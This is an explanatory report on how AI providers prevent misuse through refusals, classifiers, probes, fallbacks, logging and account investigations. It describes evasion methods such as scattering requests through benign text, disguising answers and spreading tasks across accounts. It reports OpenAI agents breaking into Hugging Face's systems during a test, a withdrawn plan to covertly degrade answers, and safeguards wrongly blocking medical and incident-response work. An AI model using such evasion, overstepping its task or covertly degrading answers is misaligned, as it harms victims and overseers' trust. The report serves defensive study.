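# Refusing Requests Up Front or Detecting and Responding to Misuse of AI Systems

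## Two points at which a provider can stop misuse

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run large AI models and give customers access over the internet. Most customers use the models to write code, draft letters or look things up, but some try to get help with fraud, malicious software or weapons. The provider, the company that runs the model, can stop them at two points. In upfront refusal, the model declines the request or a separate system blocks the answer before it reaches the user. In detect and respond, the provider lets the request through, looks for misuse in the record of use, and then acts against the user or repairs the safeguard that failed.

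A provider that refuses requests up front has to judge on little information and will turn away people who meant no harm. Waiting lets the provider learn more, but by the time it acts, the user has the answer and may have used it. How much this delay matters depends on the harm. If a fraud campaign takes thousands of messages over several weeks, the provider has time to notice it and close the account, but there may be no time to act when a single answer supplies the missing step in making a weapon.

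Misuse here means "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes" (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*), which excludes accidents and incompetence. Anderljung and Hazell concede that what counts as harmful is contentious and political. Intention is also hard to infer from text. In their example, a user who asks for the most effective ways to hack a particular network could be a criminal, or could work for the network's owner and want to find its vulnerabilities first. Help like this, which serves both legitimate and harmful ends, is called dual use.

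### The path of a request

When a user sends that question about the network to a hosted service, the text they type (the prompt) goes to the provider's computers. The provider usually adds standing instructions that the user does not see (the system prompt). Before the main model processes the prompt, a classifier may check it. A classifier is a smaller automated system that judges whether a request or an answer falls in a forbidden category. If it flags the prompt, the provider can stop the request there.

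If the prompt passes, the model itself may decline to answer. Developers train models to decline by having people or other AI systems score their answers to dangerous requests, then further training them to give the high-scoring kind of answer more often. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on misuse detectors for Google's models, treats this training as the first line of defence but not yet a robust enough one. It describes separate classifiers on prompts and answers as standard for the most advanced models.

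The provider can next check the answer. Many services show an answer as the model produces it, so an output classifier may have to work on unfinished text. If it flags the text partway through, the provider can cut the answer off, but the user keeps whatever has already appeared. A provider can also change an answer instead of stopping it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes "response steering", in which the company can add instructions to the system prompt that change how the model replies when a classifier finds signs that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware. In a narrow set of cases, the company stops the reply altogether.

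These live checks have to be fast, because the user is waiting. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, gives speed as the main difference between filters on a running system and the same kind of filter used in development. Live checks also have to be cheap to run. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each for one type of harm, over trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

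Once the provider delivers the answer, it cannot take the information back. It can still review the stored record, if it keeps one, and that review can be slower and more thorough than any live check. In its plan for models that need stricter safeguards, Anthropic pairs real-time classifiers that block with "more powerful offline classifiers" that search for jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are ways of prompting that get a model or its classifiers to allow what they are meant to stop.

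A provider can also review several conversations together. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for concerns about the account as a whole. This reveals misuse that looks harmless in any single request, such as an automated influence operation. Anthropic may then warn the user or, in severe cases, close the account.

The early part of this path looks much the same at other companies. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI lists training to refuse harmful hacking requests, further protections against misuse, monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity, and limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities. xAI's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes at length, lists refusal training, system prompts, and filters on prompts and answers.

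### Where the line between the approaches falls

Upfront refusal acts before the user gets the model's help, and detect and respond acts afterward, but both may use the same technology. A classifier that blocks requests in real time counts as upfront refusal, even though it works by detecting something, while the same classifier run overnight on stored conversations counts as detect and respond. Product language can blur this distinction. For example, Anthropic's help page *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes systems that "detect and block" risky requests, but these count as upfront refusal because the user does not get the help.

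A fallback is also a form of refusal, in which the provider sends a blocked request to a less capable model instead of leaving it unanswered. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, a reporter typed "What is protein?" and the service switched to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The reporter could still get an answer, but without the abilities that led Anthropic to restrict the stronger model.

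An account ban that follows a review of past conversations is part of detect and respond, but it also means the provider refuses everything the user asks from then on. Refusals can serve as evidence for detecting misuse. Clifford, in *Preventing AI Misuse*, describes a user whose requests an input filter repeatedly blocks. The provider may flag the user as high-risk, then send a warning, temporarily reduce access or impose a ban. Monitoring, in turn, reveals weaknesses in the filters that the provider can fix.

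### Models that users run themselves

Every step so far takes place on computers that the provider controls. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce answers. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without the developer. Neither approach works against that person, because no provider can intervene between the prompt and the answer or search a record of the exchange afterward.

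A determined user can quickly remove the safeguards included with a downloadable model. Anderljung and Hazell note that users could disable the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code. Trained refusals are somewhat harder to remove, but Clifford cites a study in which researchers removed them from several of Meta's Llama models for under $200.

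Whether these controls are available depends on who runs the model. A company that hosts an openly published model for paying customers can screen prompts and keep records like any other provider. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use, makes a related distinction between controls inside a model, which further training by a hostile user removes, and controls on the platform around it, which can persist.

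### The Misuse Chain

For hosted models, Anderljung and Hazell sort countermeasures by the stage at which they act, in a framework they call the Misuse Chain. A person who means harm first needs access to the AI model and anything else the plan requires, such as the ingredients of a toxin. Measures at this stage change what capabilities exist and who can get them. Measures at the second stage act after the misuse, by interrupting the route to harm or softening the effect. If the harm comes from people seeing a faked image, for instance, a social network might label the image or slow its spread. The last stage is the response, in which authorities punish the perpetrator, someone compensates the victims, or an institution changes its rules. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Officials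 took the comments seriously until the student admitted submitting them, and the US government's portal for federal comments later added tests to keep out automated submissions.

Upfront refusal belongs to the capability stage, where the paper places filters on prompts and answers. Detecting and responding to misuse spans more than one stage. The paper counts keeping logs as a capability-stage measure because it alters the misuse to help later measures. For example, if the provider can trace a text to an account, police with a warrant can find its author. The second stage is mostly controlled by social networks, email services and others between the misuser and the victim, rather than by the model provider.

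A ban is again hard to classify. The 2023 paper treats loss of access for apparent misusers as a restriction on capability, whereas *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell's summary of the paper, lists revoked access among the responses to harm. Either classification is defensible, because a ban comes too late to prevent harm already done but blocks the user's later requests. A ban after the fiftieth request may prevent most of the damage from a scheme that needs hundreds, but it is only a penalty if one answer was enough.

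Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer measures late in the chain. Whoever applies them knows more, including what the user produced with the model and what happened to it afterward, and so interferes less with innocent use. Law enforcement tends to work this way, finding and punishing crimes more than stopping them in advance. They argue that the case for restricting capabilities is stronger when later measures are not enough, when the potential harm is large, or when the restriction barely affects legitimate users. Their clearest example is chemical weapons, because the damage from an attack is difficult to limit and any sanction would ideally come while the attacker is still planning.

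### Counterparts in computer security

Network defenders have long used a similar division. A firewall sits between two networks and passes or drops traffic according to rules. An intrusion detection system watches for signs of an attack and raises an alert, while an intrusion prevention system also tries to stop the attack. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, Scarfone and Mell (2007) note that administrators can usually switch off the prevention features, leaving only detection. An AI provider can likewise set a classifier to block or only to flag.

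The guide also separates sensors by where they sit. Traffic has to pass through an inline sensor, which can therefore block it. A passive sensor receives a copy of the traffic and typically cannot reliably stop the original. Under heavy load, a passive sensor may miss packets of data and with them an attack, while an inline sensor can slow or interrupt the network for everyone. Live classifiers on prompts and answers correspond to inline sensors, and offline monitoring, which analyzes stored conversations, corresponds to passive ones.

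Alerts are of little use unless someone looks into them. In many organisations this is the job of a security operations centre, a team that monitors systems, investigates alarms and organises the response to real ones. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, says that how and when such a centre responds typically determines how effective it is. AI providers employ people for similar work. At Anthropic, investigators compare unusual spikes in an account's activity with normal use and check their findings against outside reports.

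Blocking kept proving incomplete, so security practice came to assume that some attacks get through. Attackers can change how an attack looks without changing its effect. Scarfone and Mell give the example of a rule that searches for an attachment named "freepics.exe" and misses the same malware when it is renamed "freepics2.exe". Other people who do damage already have permission to use the system. In *Detecting Intruders in Computer Systems*, an account of work at the research institute SRI, Lunt argued that even the most secure systems are open to abuse by insiders, and that records of activity may be the only way to catch them. The US National Security Agency's *Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines* have since made it a design principle to assume that a breach is inevitable or has probably already happened, so defenders keep monitoring and limiting access inside the network as well as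 at its edge.

A person misusing an AI system is more like Lunt's insider than an intruder trying to get past a firewall. Someone who asks how to break into a network has a valid account, and only their requests, or a pattern across them, give grounds for suspicion. The comparison is weaker for victims. A security team protects its own organisation and can look for damage on its own machines, whereas the victim of AI misuse is usually a stranger to the provider, which may never learn of the harm.

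Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2026, acknowledged that no AI system then on the market had perfectly robust defences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests combining several imperfect layers, such as safety training, filters on prompts and answers, and content monitors.

### Detection rate, false positive rate and base rate

Any system that sorts harmful from harmless requests will miss some harmful ones and flag some harmless ones, whether it blocks requests or only raises an alarm. Its detection rate is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI tool for recognising AI-written text that flagged 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. Setting such a system to flag more cases generally raises both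 rates. Scarfone and Mell report that many organisations accept more false alarms, and the extra staff time they require, to miss fewer attacks.

The harm from a false positive depends on what the provider does with the flag. If a live classifier blocks the response, an innocent user immediately loses the answer. A flag sent to a reviewer takes up the reviewer's time, but it harms the user only if the reviewer also gets it wrong.

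The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful. It depends on the users, not on how good the detector is. When misuse is rare, even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections, because there are so many more harmless requests than harmful ones.

Anderljung and Hazell combine these quantities in a rule for judging a measure. In their formula, the Targetedness Ratio is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, multiplied by how strongly the measure affects the misuses it catches compared with the legitimate uses it catches. The Value Ratio compares the number of misuses with the number of legitimate uses, and the average harm of a misuse with the average value of a legitimate use. The product of the two ratios is the harm a measure prevents divided by the value it destroys, so by this rule a measure is worth having when the product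 exceeds one. A low base rate lowers the product, and only a very accurate detector or a very grave harm can offset that.

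## Refusing and blocking at the moment of the request

### Refusals trained into the model

Having the model itself decline a harmful request takes the fewest resources, because the model has to process the request anyway and no second system is needed. A model can also give a partial answer, for example by explaining how a poison affects the body without explaining how to make it. OpenAI's main safety tests allow for this by scoring whether a response stays within the company's policies, which both a partial answer and a flat refusal can do.

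OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores for how Astra handled biology requests. Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 on the most dangerous requests, up from 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.970 on dual-use requests, up from 0.911. It also refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests, twice Sol's rate of 1.1%. OpenAI drew the prompts from artificial data, attack exercises and real use, so these rates do not describe everyday traffic.

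Refusal training is weaker against people who set out to defeat it. Shortly before the release, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. According to the system card, OpenAI builds tests of this kind by instructing other AI models to write prompts that get past GPT models. It then runs the prompts against the bare model, without the classifiers that protect it in the product. Half the prompts come from an attacking model that OpenAI did not use to produce training data, so Astra could not have done well just by learning the patterns in one attacking model's prompts.

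The result is good evidence that Astra's own refusals are harder to bypass than Sol's. It does not mean that 8.5% of attempts at cyber misuse succeed, since real attackers also have to get past the classifiers and most of them do not write prompts this carefully. The test probably exaggerates the gap between the two models, because the attacking models aimed their prompts at earlier GPT models, which OpenAI expected to score low for that reason. The 91.5% also doesn't measure how often Astra refuses legitimate security work.

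An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent, but it shows why a refusal rate per prompt can be a poor guide to security. OpenAI runs a separate test in which an attacking model adapts over several turns, and the defence counts as successful only if all of a set number of attempts fail. Astra did better than earlier models on this test as well.

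OpenAI has also trained Astra to work with more than one refusal boundary. For accounts it considers higher risk, the company can switch on a stricter setting that makes the model refuse most of the dual-use cyber requests it would normally accept. A user's earlier behavior can therefore affect which requests the model refuses.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how much separate classifiers add to a model's own refusals. They tested a Claude model on chemical weapons jailbreak attempts kept out of the training data. The model refused 14% of them on its own and over 95% with classifiers checking its prompts and answers.

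The classifiers learn from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that lists forbidden and permitted kinds of content. The rules forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals, for example, but permit explaining high-school chemistry. A model without refusal training writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers. To add variety, the developers have models translate and paraphrase this material, combine it with known jailbreaks, and invent new attacks. The classifiers train on the resulting labelled examples, so when a new danger appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new data. The permitted categories are essential to limiting needless refusals because they give the classifiers examples of harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones.

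One classifier checks the prompt. The other checks the unfinished answer and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer. It also has to stop promptly. In one trial, a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and for a while this looked like a successful jailbreak.

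Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on most questions in a field. They reasoned that an amateur trying to make a weapon needs detailed, reliable help with many steps and cannot check the answers, so a jailbreak that unlocks only one answer is of limited use. This reasoning does not apply to harms that need only one answer.

To look for universal jailbreaks, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. The testers had to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answered at even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused many more harmless requests than later versions. A later version stopped over 95% of jailbreaks in automated tests, while raising refusals on Anthropic's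 live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The best evidence from human attackers therefore comes from a different system than the evidence that the added refusals and computation are tolerable.

A year later, the same company published a second study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which started from the weaknesses of the first design. It found that attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to anyone who had not seen the prompt. Applying two of these disguises to Claude Opus 4 also lowered its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap between the two worried the researchers, since it suggests that attackers could find disguises that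 reduce accuracy less.

Their remedy was an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. Testers had found four jailbreaks that worked on all the target questions against the older design, after an average of 27 hours each. They found one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The new classifier needed 50% more computing power than the older pair of classifiers.

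### Cheap probes and costlier second checks

Most requests are clearly harmless, so a provider can save money by running a cheap check on every request and an expensive one only on those that look doubtful. The cheapest check so far is a probe. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which encode information about the text. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability: p = σ(w·x + b), where x is the activations, w the weights, b a constant and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

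In Anthropic's final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's and refuses if the total is too high. Because a flag from the probe only triggers a second check, Anthropic can make the probe very sensitive without turning away many users.

The table compares Cunningham and colleagues' measurements of this system and the earlier designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that extracted answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

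| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and clear. The differences in security among the three newer designs are much less certain, because the figure for the last design rests on one successful attack in about 198,000 attempts and the figure for the exchange classifier on two in 226,000. Nobody in the paid testing programme found a universal jailbreak that made either two-stage design answer in as much detail as an unguarded model. Expert testers outside the programme did find such jailbreaks for the version without a probe, using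 automated tools and a great deal of effort.

Most of the improvement in refusal rates did not come from the probe. The final system refused 0.05% of queries in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 0.38-point increase in the 2025 paper, but the older design refused only 0.073% in the newer study. These rates are also for classifiers that cover only weapons of mass destruction, a subject few people ask about.

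Hacking requests are harder to separate from ordinary work because they resemble defensive security questions and even everyday programming. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the researchers' preferred probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless security questions. It missed 8.6% of plainly worded attack requests, 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, and 42% of requests that another AI model had rewritten to hide the attack in a narrative. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as a classifier, missed only 21% of the rewritten requests, but it wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless security questions and cost more than 10,000 times as much to run.

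Sending the probe's least certain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash brought the overall error below that of either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of uncertainty overlap. A basic probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of attacks placed inside very long ones. Even the improved probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

The researchers' definition of overall error includes a judgement about who should bear the mistakes. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and a missed attack as two and a half times as bad as a false alarm on a harmless security question. A system tuned this way raises few false alarms for the average user but many for people who work in security, so a low refusal rate over all traffic can hide a high rate for that profession.

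OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for Astra. In higher-risk uses, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen if the model's activations suggest that it is about to produce something harmful. A second check then examines the answer, and the system either resumes or blocks it. Throughout the service, a fast classifier also looks for conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower model that reasons about which category of risk, if any, the answer falls into.

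An outside test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio gives some idea of how well all these layers work together in biology. SecureBio gave the protected model requests that it thought a safe system should refuse, mixed with harmless ones. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 82.9% of the first group, up from 66.2% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%.

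### The safety margin of Claude Fable 5

A classifier's threshold determines which doubtful requests it blocks. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and calls this band the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a much larger margin for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin is larger because Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts.

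The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A weak jailbreak may move a request just past the classifier's boundary, where it reaches only harmless material that Anthropic had blocked as a precaution. Anthropic says the bypass that outside researchers reported in June 2026 was this kind of jailbreak.

When a request falls within the margin, the user gets a fallback, which at launch was an answer from the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported at the time that the safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That upper limit is far above the 0.05% of queries in the classifier study, but the two figures are not directly comparable because a session can contain many queries and Fable's safeguards cover more subjects.

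For cybersecurity, Anthropic has published the four categories that its classifiers should distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power or water systems; evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (simulated attacks on a system to test its defences); writing exploits; finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
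| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding; installing patches; analysing logs; responding to incidents; taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from false positives |

The top category contains activities that help attackers far more than defenders, though defenders regularly use some of them. In the second category, the legitimate and harmful versions of the work can be identical. The difference is, in Anthropic's words, "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The boundary between high-risk and low-risk vulnerability finding depends on what other companies' models can do. If those models catch up, a vulnerability search that Fable 5 now blocks could move into the low-risk category, because blocking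 it would no longer do much to hinder attackers.

Anthropic began with a much broader rule for biology, blocking almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5. Its assessments had found that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not get elsewhere. The company knew that the classifier would also block many harmless questions, but it said that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Launching with the broad block gave users in other fields the model earlier, while the blocking mainly affected biologists.

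Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) describes how the company then narrowed the block. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now usually get through. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

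The 85% fall came without any change to the model, which suggests that much of the original blocking was due to a crude classifier and could have been avoided with more time. The figure would be more informative if Anthropic had also reported how many harmful requests each version missed, but it says only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content.

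A fallback can also be invisible. Anthropic first planned to secretly lower the quality of Fable 5's answers to people who seemed to be developing competing language models. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust the model's answers or measure its abilities, and within days the company switched to a visible fallback, according to Understanding AI. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). A visible fallback lets users rephrase the question or go elsewhere instead of unknowingly relying on a weakened answer. But visibility also helps attackers. OpenAI tells its own testers which layer blocked them because this makes weak points much easier to find.

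### What wrongful blocks cost

For many users, a fallback is a small nuisance, but it is a bigger problem for people whose work resembles the misuse that the classifier is meant to detect. Before the August update, clinicians could lose Fable 5's help with ordinary medical questions. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complained on X that the classifier treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. One complaint doesn't show how common such blocks were, but it fits Anthropic's description of the classifier as very broad.

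OpenAI has compared Astra's performance on security work under its ordinary safeguards and under Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders. On test tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates that a vulnerability is real, Astra completed 2.4% with the ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. On simulated attacks to test a network's defences, the share rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The model could do most of this work, but the ordinary safeguards prevented it. A defender without special access can still get help finding and repairing vulnerabilities, but will have trouble showing which of them an attacker could use.

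These interruptions can also affect people outside security teams. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its checks might slow or stop legitimate tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, especially when an AI agent works for a long time. The company expected the checks to disrupt legitimate work more at launch than it ultimately wanted.

Safeguards blocked a defender in July 2026, after an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's security staff had a record of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder and first tried to reconstruct the attack using leading commercial models over the internet. This meant submitting the attacker's actual commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights,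 on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that it thought would usually take days.

Hugging Face's original statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), does not name the models that blocked the work. A later account, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. If that is right, these models blocked log analysis and incident response, both of which Anthropic lists as benign. Hugging Face did not know at first which model had attacked it. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's own agents, which had compromised Hugging Face's systems while taking a hacking test. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes its normal production safeguards would have prevented the intrusion.

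Hugging Face complained that the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, and that the attacker had not been bound by any usage policy. It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware, which also keeps stolen passwords and attack data in-house. But it added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The company did not estimate how much time it lost. It had the skills and equipment to switch models in the middle of an emergency, which a hospital or small business under attack might lack.

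### What a single request reveals about intent

Better classifiers can reduce mistakes like the block on "What is protein?", where the text shows that the request is harmless. They cannot solve the problem in Anthropic's high-risk category, because a researcher and a criminal may send exactly the same words, and a system that has only those words must treat both senders alike. The main argument against relying on refusal is that, for much dual-use work, a single request does not contain enough information to justify a decision.

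Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, written in 2024 by a company that tests AI systems for security risks, adds that a stated purpose does not show that a request is legitimate, since anyone can claim to be testing their own system. A harmful task can also be split into steps that look innocent. For instance, a program that scans a network for openings is little more than a list of addresses and code that tries to connect to each one. In biology, sophisticated attackers know how to present dangerous work as ordinary research, and some ordinary research requires dangerous material. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

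The usual reply is that a provider does not need to know a user's intent if one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. Under Anderljung and Hazell's rule, blocking every request of a certain kind is worthwhile when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × V, where p is the probability that such a request is harmful, H is the harm the model's help would add, and V is the value a legitimate user loses when blocked. If H is a million times as large as V, the provider should block even when only a few requests in a million are harmful. Anthropic reasons this way about biology, where it judged that misuse could be catastrophic.

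A fallback strengthens this reply, because legitimate users still get an answer and lose only the difference in quality between the two models. H should likewise include only the harm that the strong model adds beyond what an attacker could already do with weaker models, search engines and textbooks. Refusing to explain something available from any of these sources slightly inconveniences legitimate users and hinders attackers almost not at all. Irregular therefore recommends more caution with expert-level techniques than with undergraduate course material. Few people need expert techniques, and they often work for known organisations, so a provider can more easily check who they are.

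The reply works less well for cybersecurity. Nobody can measure H for an attack that has not happened, and a provider that assumes a large enough value can justify blocking almost anything. V can also be large. A defender who cannot confirm that a vulnerability is dangerous may leave it open, and an incident responder who cannot analyse an intrusion may leave the attacker inside the network. A wrongful block then causes some of the harm that the safeguard exists to prevent. When a provider wrongly blocks a question about modifying a virus, the legitimate user usually loses time or convenience, while helping the wrong person could do far greater harm. That is a good reason to accept more wrongful blocks in biology than in security, even if a classifier is equally accurate in both.

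A provider can also use information beyond the text of the request. Irregular suggests considering how long the user has had an account, what they have asked before, and how long ago a vulnerability became public. An exploit for an old vulnerability does little damage if most systems have been patched. The provider can then choose a response between help and refusal, such as answering while monitoring the account or asking for proof of identity first.

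OpenAI does not expect every block to hold, even for biological weapons. It is less concerned about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards, because it thinks an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help at several steps. If so, a safeguard that occasionally fails can still stop the project, and the attacker's repeated attempts give the provider more chances to notice the misuse.

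## Detecting misuse across conversations and accounts

Repeated requests leave a history, and a history can reveal misuse that no single request would. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to a romance scammer, and that scammers are three times as likely as other users to ask for help translating an affectionate message. Someone who asks once is still almost certainly innocent, since the odds have risen only from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. Each further request multiplies the odds again:

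odds after n requests = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

For each request, r is how many times more likely a scammer is to send it than another user. If about one account in 10,000 belongs to a scammer, ten independent requests with r = 3 multiply the odds that an account is a scammer's by about 59,000, to roughly six to one.

Real requests are not independent. A novelist, or someone in a long-distance relationship, may send hundreds of affectionate messages for one innocent reason, so the tenth adds much less evidence than the first. The formula still shows why spreading a task over several accounts weakens checks on each one. If ten accounts send one request each and the provider examines every account separately, the odds for each stay at 3 in 10,000. The provider has to work out which requests belong together before it can combine the evidence.

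### From a first signal to an investigation

An investigation can start from a classifier's flag, a series of blocked prompts or a sudden increase in an account's activity. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a short description of the company's investigations, also lists leads from its enforcement staff, "intelligence partners" and public sources. Outside leads are valuable because other companies see different parts of the same crime. For example, a messaging service may receive complaints from a scam's victims, while the AI provider has only the scammer's drafts.

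People cannot read all the traffic of a large service, so automated systems score conversations, group similar ones and link accounts that seem to belong together. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026), a study of misuse spread over many conversations, suggests linking accounts by payment method, device, login token or internet address, which are harder to change than a user ID. None of these links is conclusive. For example, everyone in a university building may share an internet address.

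The worst cases go to human investigators. At Anthropic, they work out what the user was doing and how, and they identify who was behind it "where the evidence allows". The company then bans the accounts, uses what they find to improve its classifiers and policies, and sometimes shares the findings with governments or other companies. Identifying the user is the least certain step, because investigators can read the user's requests in stored conversations but the name on the account may be false. The provider can ban an account without knowing who owns it, but the owner's identity matters if that person returns under a different name.

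A lead from WhatsApp prompted OpenAI to investigate a coordinated network of ChatGPT accounts, described in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). The network very likely originated in Cambodia, probably in or around Poipet, a city that news reports have linked to scam compounds. The users used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for fake dating profiles, fake investment experts and fake police officers. They also made images of forged passports and trading screens. Some did office work for the operation, such as drafting staff announcements and recording workers' debts and fines.

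Many of these requests, such as translating love letters or writing staff notices, would look ordinary alone, but it is unusual for one organisation to do both and also forge passports. Some of the conversations about office work also referred to apparent detention and escape attempts, which suggested to OpenAI that some of the scammers were themselves victims of trafficking.

OpenAI banned the accounts and passed information on to other companies and the authorities. It estimates from the scammers' messages that they may have contacted hundreds of targets, but it could not verify their claims that individual victims had lost thousands of dollars. The case is good evidence that tips are useful but weaker evidence that OpenAI's own detection works, because the company does not say whether its systems had flagged any of the accounts before WhatsApp got in touch, or how long the network had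 been using ChatGPT.

### Known signatures and unusual behaviour

Computer security has two classic ways of detecting an attack. Signature detection compares activity with patterns from known attacks. Anomaly detection looks for departures from normal behaviour, so it needs no prior description of the attack.

Dorothy Denning described a general form of anomaly detection in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She hypothesized that people who break into a computer system, or abuse their access to it, will use it abnormally. The detection system builds a statistical profile of each user from records such as login times and commands run, then compares new activity with the profile. In one version, it calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ (a measure of spread) of past values, and raises an alarm when a new value x satisfies |x − μ| > d × σ, where the administrator chooses d. Whatever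 the shape of the distribution, at most 1/d² of values lie that far from the mean, so with d = 4 no more than 6.25% of normal values can cause a false alarm.

For an AI provider, a signature might be the text of a known jailbreak, a script from an earlier scam or a piece of known malware. Matching takes little compute and is accurate when someone copies the original, and a reviewer can see exactly what matched. But a person can phrase the same request in many ways, so exact matching misses far more in conversation than in network traffic, where an attack often has to contain particular bytes to work. Trained classifiers can recognise variants, but only if they have learned what makes a request harmful and not just what past examples looked like.

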